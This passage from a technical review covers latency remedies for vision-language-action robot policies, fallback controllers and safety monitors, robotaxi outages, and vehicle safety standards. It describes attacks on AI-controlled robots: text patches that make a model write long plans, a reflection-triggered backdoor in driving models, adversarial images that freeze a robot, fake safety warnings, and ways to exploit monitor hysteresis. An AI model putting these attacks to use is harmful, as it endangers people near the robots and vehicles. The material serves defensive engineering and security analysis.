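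VLASH instead corrects the policy's information about the robot. If a hand is at 10 cm and the robot has committed to three more movements of 1 cm each, VLASH gives the policy a hand position of 13 cm. This requires no new picture because the robot's commands are already available, but it does not update the position of other moving objects, such as a cup.

*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compares these methods with A2C2, a small network that adjusts every action using the latest observation. The table shows approximate success rates on LIBERO with SmolVLA, a small VLA policy. Ranges cover different training settings or rounded readings.

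| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 actions |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking at run time | 75% | 20% |
| Real-time chunking through training | 57–60% | 25–33% |
| VLASH, trained on long delays | 57–61% | 55–56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

VLASH had an unrealistic advantage in this test because the experiment supplied the true future state. The robot's commands were velocities and its recorded state was a position, so adding the commands to the state would not have predicted the future state correctly. A2C2 did not need the future state, but the test setup suited it. The robot carried out all 50 actions of each chunk, so the last action was 49 steps old even without a delay, and A2C2's correction at every step could improve many old actions.

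Run-time chunking also lengthens the delay it is meant to hide. On an RTX 3090, it raised the time per chunk from 405 to 470 ms, while the training version added no time. On Kinetix, a set of simpler simulated control tasks with shorter chunks, the training version stayed much more stable as the delay grew. The best remedy therefore depends partly on chunk length.

*DEFLECT* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to anticipate how the scene will change. It uses recorded demonstrations, which include the later pictures as well. A frozen copy of the policy computes one chunk of actions from an old picture and another from a later one. The policy being trained receives only the old picture and learns to prefer the chunk computed from the later one. The method assumes that this chunk is better and does not run both chunks to check.

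With a delay of four actions, DEFLECT raised GR00T N1.7's success rate on LIBERO from 50.4% to 73.1%. Longer training without the preference step raised it to 62.3%, so about half of the gain came from the extra training. For a π0.5 policy that already used VLASH, DEFLECT added only 1.4 points at the same delay.

On real robots, the DEFLECT policy completed a task with a cup on a conveyor belt in 96.7% of trials, compared with 86.7% for VLASH and 76.7% without a remedy. Each method had 30 trials, so DEFLECT succeeded in three more than VLASH. A policy can learn how far a belt usually carries a cup, but it cannot tell from an old image that someone has just stopped the belt.

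### Reacting sooner

If an event occurs just after the camera takes a picture, the policy cannot respond until it has processed the next one. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *FASTER* that π0.5 on an RTX 4090 needs 80 ms per chunk and can start a new one every 100 ms. Its reaction time therefore ranges from 80 to 180 ms and averages 130 ms.

FASTER uses the fact that the first actions in a chunk are easier to predict than later ones. It finishes the first action after one refinement step instead of ten and sends it to the robot immediately, while the action expert continues with the rest. This cut π0.5's average reaction time to 112 ms on the RTX 4090, and from 470 to 372 ms on the much slower RTX 4060. The improvement is far smaller than tenfold because the vision-language model still has to process the image first. X-VLA, whose action expert takes up more of the total time, improved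 from 600 to 229 ms on the RTX 4060. In a table-tennis test with a real arm, π0.5 scored higher with FASTER than with the other methods on both processors.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)*, instead run the policy's vision-language model and action expert separately. The action expert uses a fresh camera image and the latest available output of the vision-language model, which may be several steps old. Producing a chunk of actions takes 50 ms whether the vision-language model has 0.8 or 8 billion parameters, compared with 103 to 243 ms when the action expert had to wait for that model.

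In simulation, DASH raised success by 1.0 to 5.9 points, though with 250 runs per setting, some of that gain could be chance. On a real humanoid, it succeeded in 23 of 24 attempts at picking up and placing objects, compared with 16 of 24 for the undivided policy. The two systems also aligned overlapping chunks differently, so the test does not show how much the separation itself contributed. The objects in these tasks hardly moved.

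### Irregular delays and faults

Most of the evidence for these remedies involves steady delays. Agouzoul and the DEFLECT simulations held the delay constant within each test, and Lu and colleagues treat latency as constant in their analysis. Delays on real robots vary somewhat, but the results above do not isolate the effect of this variation, and none come from tests with hardware faults or attacks. Agouzoul expects methods that account for delay to have a larger advantage when the delay varies, but did not test this.

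DASH is designed for variable computation times, so it measures the actual interval between chunks before blending their overlapping predictions. If a new chunk arrives after 30 ms and each action lasts 50 ms, it shifts the old predictions by 0.6 of an action instead of rounding to a whole one. Wang and colleagues attribute the humanoid's better results to this alignment. The alignment corrects ordinary timing variation, which is a milder problem than a long stall.

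A long stall can use up the chunk. In the example at the start of this section, suppose each chunk contains ten actions. Lazy execution normally uses the third to seventh, which leaves three in reserve. A computation that usually takes 100 ms can therefore take up to 250 ms before the robot runs out of actions. If a fault damages the policy's weights and reloading them takes one second, the reserve is far too small. A chunk of 50 actions would last long enough, but the robot would be acting on information more than a second old.

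A remedy can also fail when the delay differs from the one it is designed for. If VLASH assumes a delay of 100 ms and the computation takes 300 ms, a hand moving at 0.1 m/s will be 2 cm past the position the policy planned from. Real-time chunking has a similar weakness. If the robot has carried out more old actions than expected, the new chunk may not follow smoothly from them. A success rate measured at a constant delay of 200 ms is therefore a poor guide to how well a policy will work if it usually takes 80 ms but occasionally takes a second.

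### Attacks that make a model write more

Some robots use a model that writes out its reasoning or plan before acting. The model produces one token at a time until it generates an end marker or reaches a length limit, so the delay grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text. *Overthinking* attacks increase the delay by making the model write more. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who places text in the robot's view, for example on a printed patch. The attacker must be able to show the model inputs and observe how the robot responds, but does not need the model's weights.

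The language model on the DGX Spark described earlier generates a token about every 70 ms, so a 20-token plan takes 1.4 seconds. If text in the scene makes the model write 200 tokens, the plan takes 14 seconds, even though the user's instruction has not changed.

Gu and colleagues describe a version for driving models that an attacker plants during training. The model behaves normally until its camera image contains a certain pattern of reflections, and then it writes unusually long answers. Among the attacks they reviewed on robots and vehicles controlled by such models, this was the only one with a measured increase in computation. VidDoS, a related attack on models that interpret video, used one prepared patch to increase answer length more than 205-fold and response time more than 15-fold. The researchers tested it on three video models, not on a robot.

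A hard limit on the number of tokens bounds this kind of delay. If a plan normally needs 20 tokens and the limit is 40, an attacker can at most double its length, though the model may reach the limit before it has stated what to do. An instruction to be brief does not guarantee a bound, because the model may not follow it. Policies that produce only actions, with a fixed chunk length and number of refinement steps, generate no text for an attacker to lengthen.

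### Attacks that freeze the robot

An attacker can also stop a robot without slowing its computer. *FreezeVLA* (2025) describes an attack that alters the camera image so that the robot stops responding to commands. To make one image work with many instructions, the attack first replaces words in an instruction with synonyms that make freezing less likely. It then adjusts the image until the robot freezes despite the new wording. Gu and colleagues report an average success rate of 76.2% across three VLA models and four benchmarks.

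Semantic-DoS, another attack in the survey, exploits a robot's safety training. The attacker plays a phrase of one to five tokens that sounds like a safety warning, and the robot makes a protective stop. Its highest success rate was 98.3%.

Gu and colleagues do not count either attack as a latency attack, because neither study showed an increase in computation or response time. A watchdog or a token limit would not help, because the policy still produces its output on time and that output keeps the robot still. The robot could check whether it is making progress on its task, but it would still have difficulty distinguishing a false warning from a real one, which it should obey.

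## Fallback controllers, safe stops and safety standards

When a machine cannot safely miss another deadline, a *fallback controller*, simpler and easier to trust than the main one, has to take over. The usual arrangement is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s so that engineers could test new control software on a running machine. If the new software malfunctioned, the old software took back control. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, which had backup control laws based on those of the older 747.

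### Simplex for a neural controller

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to learned controllers. It treats the neural network as untrustworthy and runs it under ordinary Linux. The fallback controller and a *safety monitor* run in a separate, trusted compartment of the same chip. A hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating systems, gives each compartment its own processor cores and memory. Only the trusted compartment can drive the motors, so an attacker who takes over the Linux side can send bad commands to that compartment, or send none, but can't move the machine directly.

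Their first machine was a pendulum balanced upright on a rotating arm. Its state x consists of two angles and two speeds, which the monitor reduces to a single index, xᵀPx. The matrix P comes from an analysis of the fallback controller. As long as the index is below 1, the fallback should be able to bring the pendulum back upright. The monitor switches to the fallback when the index reaches 1 or when a new command has not arrived from the network. It returns control to the network only when the index falls below 0.1. Because the index grows with the square of the deviation, the deviation must first shrink to about a third (√0.1 ≈ 0.32) of the value that triggered the switch.

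The network does not need its own proof because the analysis covers only the fallback. The method described earlier for safely skipping control steps relies on the same principle.

The pendulum's control task ran every 4 ms. In 10,000 measurements, the round trip through the neural network took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms, so the slowest finished with about 0.02 ms to spare. A later round trip may well take longer, but the monitor would then detect that the command was missing.

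The second machine was a wheeled rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s and a LiDAR that measured distances ten times a second. The monitor limited the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s near an obstacle and to 1 m/s closer in, and stopped it when it came very close. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 ms. When they simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed limit, the rover still finished the course, although the monitor had to slow it several times.

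None of the reported tests delayed or stopped the network's output, so the claim that the architecture handles missed deadlines is based only on its design. Both networks were also small enough to run on ordinary processor cores. A large perception network on a GPU would put much more load on the shared memory, and the fallback would depend on the hypervisor's cache partitions and bandwidth limits to stay on time.

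### What monitors catch and miss

A watchdog detects that a program has stopped responding. A freshness check, like the one for the pendulum, tests whether a new message has arrived. A data-age check compares the current time with the time the original measurement was taken. The table shows how each would respond to five disturbances in a perception task that should deliver a result every 100 ms.

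| Disturbance | Watchdog | Freshness check | Data-age check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program hangs | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it |
| Each frame takes 180 ms to process | Misses it if the timeout is longer | Detects it | Detects it if the age limit is below 180 ms |
| A queue delivers one-second-old results on schedule | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it |
| An attacker gives old scans new timestamps | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
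| The list of objects is punctual but empty | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

A watchdog can even miss a hang if a separate part of the program sends the signal that resets the timer.

The rover's monitor instead checked the distance to the nearest obstacle. Such a check can catch all five disturbances because it doesn't depend on what went wrong, but it reacts only once the obstacle is close. It also needs a sensor that the disturbance has not affected. The rover's monitor and neural network used the same LiDAR, so false data could have caused errors in both.

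### The time budget

Detecting a fault is useful only if the fallback can still prevent the harm. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, defines the *fault-tolerant time interval* as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The fallback has to satisfy

detection time + switching time + physical reaction time ≤ fault-tolerant time interval

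Suppose a car's perception fails just as a stationary obstacle comes within its 50 m range, and the fallback brakes at 6 m/s². From a speed of v, the car needs v²/12 metres to stop. It can use up the rest of the 50 m before it starts to brake, so the interval is

(50 − v²/12) / v

At 20 m/s, braking takes 33.3 m, which leaves 16.7 m, or 0.83 seconds.

The monitor in this example declares a fault when 300 ms have passed without a new result. It checks every 20 ms, so detection takes up to 320 ms. The next control job issues the brake command within 30 ms, and the brakes take 200 ms to build pressure. The total is 550 ms, which leaves 280 ms to spare.

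At 22 m/s, the interval is only 0.44 seconds, so the same fallback is too slow. The 10% increase in speed almost halves the time available. A 550 ms fallback is fast enough only up to about 21.4 m/s, or 77 km/h.

Halving the timeout to 150 ms would raise that speed to only 22.2 m/s, and a single result more than 50 ms late could then trigger the brakes. Slowing down helps much more. At 10 m/s, the interval is 4.2 seconds, long enough to reload a damaged network in one second and keep driving. At 20 m/s, the reload alone would take longer than the interval, so the fallback would have to brake during it.

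With a slow switch, the monitor must also act while the machine is still well within its limits. In the earlier single-number example, suppose the fallback can recover from an error of up to 1.5 and the error grows by a factor of 1.2 in each period without a good command. The monitor must act when the error reaches 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25 if the switch takes one period, or 1.5 / 1.2³ ≈ 0.87 if it takes three.

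The pendulum's monitor would need to predict the next state, rather than check the current one, to give a strict guarantee. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. The pendulum never left the region in a single step during their experiments, but they recommend that other designers allow for the possibility.

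### Switching too often

A monitor that acts earlier will more often interrupt a main controller that was handling the situation. The rover's designers kept the safety zones at its sides small because it drove through a corridor about two metres wide, where larger zones would have caused many unnecessary stops. Alternating between two controllers can also make a machine unstable, even if either controller alone would keep it stable.

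The gap between the pendulum's two thresholds, called *hysteresis*, prevents rapid switching. Graded limits, like those of the rover, make a false alarm less disruptive, because the machine slows down instead of stopping.

Hysteresis gives an attacker an advantage, though. Suppose a car returns to its main controller after ten seconds without a late result. An attacker who can delay perception for 0.3 seconds in every ten could keep the car on its fallback indefinitely while interfering only 3% of the time. If a person has to approve the restart, as with the rover's emergency stop, one successful attack halts the machine until someone responds.

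An attacker who could stop every car of the same model might block a city's roads, although stopping a single car on a quiet street is probably less serious than making it crash. A fallback that keeps the car driving slowly gives the attacker less to gain, provided it uses sensors and processors that the attack does not reach.

### When stopping is the hazard

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, according to a police officer quoted by Reuters (2026). Some passengers were stranded on an expressway. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) mentions minor collisions but no injuries. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes online videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis.

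Police attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure and did not describe it as an attack. Baidu had not commented on the cause by late April, when The Star published *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). It is unclear whether the failure involved late computation or lost communication. A stationary car on an expressway is a hazard to its passengers and to the traffic behind it, whatever made it stop.

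Pulling over can be dangerous too. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, the robotaxi stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Cruise said in its recall that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact and tried to pull out of traffic. The decision was wrong rather than late, but a fallback that always pulls over would pose the same danger.

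To leave a motorway safely, a car needs enough working sensors and computers to find a gap and steer to the hard shoulder. Engineers call a system that can keep operating after a failure *fail-operational*. The second computer described earlier can provide this ability, as can a smaller perception network with its own processor, which is cheaper. Both add expense and use power even when nothing is wrong, and a smaller network may recognise fewer objects, so the car would have to slow down.

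UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the system must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins to stop the car. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car covers 361 m in that time. After a severe failure, the system may begin the stop immediately.

An aircraft cannot simply stop. After the timestamp error described earlier, the Mars helicopter Ingenuity swung back and forth but landed safely. NASA credited the safe landing partly to generous stability margins and partly to a decision to ignore the navigation camera during the final descent. This left the helicopter with less information, but the timing error did not affect the information it still used.

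### Waiting for remote help

Some vehicles rely on remote staff in uncertain situations, so the staff's response time adds to the vehicle's reaction time. During the San Francisco power cut described earlier, on 20 December 2025, requests from Waymo's cars to remote staff rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and the cars waited longer for answers.

Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car resumed driving by itself. Waymo said some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo counted stops, and one car could stop several times. SFCTA also reports at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve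 a car, which agrees well with the remaining 4% of stops.

Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., but this did not immediately clear the streets. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A disabled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. The agency cautions that it cannot fully separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the power cut.

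Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Waymo did not mention lost communication in its public explanation, so there is no good evidence that network failures stopped the cars.

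Stopping made sense for each car by itself, but the cars all needed the same staff, and some blocked one another. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, staff may have to free certain cars before others can move, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there request help less often. These changes reduce the demand on staff, much as a cap on candidate boxes reduces a detector's work, but they apply mainly to power cuts. An earthquake or a flood could produce different requests, so San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to have companies test those plans in exercises with the city.

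### What the standards require

Among the main ISO standards for road vehicles, ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, ISO 21448 with systems that work as designed but not well enough, and ISO/SAE 21434 with attacks. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the first two to AI components. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish more quickly than a full standard. Unlike these documents, UN regulations are binding on manufacturers seeking approval for a vehicle in countries that apply them.

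| Document | Faults | Attacks | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) | Random hardware faults and design errors in electrical and electronic systems | Asks safety and cybersecurity teams to communicate | Safety mechanisms must act within the fault-tolerant time interval; other software must not block or delay critical software |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Leaves them to ISO 26262 | Excludes them | Sets no general deadline, but slow performance can count as an inadequacy |
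| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Hardware errors, design errors and inadequate outputs in AI components | Does not list them among the causes it covers | Builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Outside its scope unless an attacker causes them | Requires analysis and treatment of threats throughout a vehicle's life | Sets no deadlines, but treats availability as a property to protect |
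| UN Regulation No. 155 (2021) | Outside its scope unless an attacker causes them | Requires a cybersecurity management system; its list of threats includes flooding a CAN bus | Sets no response times |
| UN Regulation No. 157 (2021) | Requires a safe response to failures | Refers to Regulation No. 155 | Normally requires ten seconds between the request to the driver and the stop |

ISO 26262 is the most specific about random faults. For the most critical functions, its target is fewer than 10 dangerous hardware failures per billion hours. If a chip has 50,000 transient faults per billion hours, as in the earlier example, no more than about one in 5,000 may cause a dangerous failure. The rest must be harmless, or the car must handle them in time.

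Dividing the standards by cause is awkward for late results, because a 400 ms delay in perception leaves the car the same amount of time to react whatever caused it. The delay falls under ISO 26262 if a flipped bit caused it, ISO 21448 if the street was unusually crowded, and ISO/SAE 21434 if someone caused it by projecting a pattern onto a wall.

Separate analyses can also allocate the same spare time twice. The braking example had 280 ms to spare at 20 m/s. A safety team might use 200 ms of that to recover from a memory error, and a security team might use 150 ms to check a suspicious message. Either delay fits alone, but if both occur before the same stop, they add up to 350 ms and the car brakes 70 ms too late.

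Of the documents in the table, Regulation No. 157 comes closest to covering faults, attacks and timing together, but it applies only to automated lane keeping and leaves the details of attacks to another regulation. None of the six sets a common time budget for all three.

A broader UN regulation is not yet in force as of December 2026. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. They include a regulation for countries that approve vehicles under a shared UN agreement, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, lists as No. 185. The United Nations (2026) announced that it had received the draft on 28 July. Countries have six months from the notification to object, so the objection period runs until at least late January 2027.

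According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, the new rules rely less on fixed tests than on a *safety case* (a documented argument that the vehicle is safe), the maker's safety management and monitoring of vehicles in use. A June 2026 proposal for the parallel global technical regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), concerns how makers describe a system's response to failures, such as fallback operation, redundancy or the removal of automated functions.

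A safety case could cover faults, interference and attacks in one argument, because it concerns the whole vehicle. Feng and colleagues think that the traditional separation of safety from security is already ending, and cite ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI that offers guidance but sets no requirements. To measure recovery, they suggest injecting a fault and recording how often the fallback succeeds and how long it takes. Testers could repeat this with a competing program and with a crafted image, and compare all the results with the same fault-tolerant time interval.
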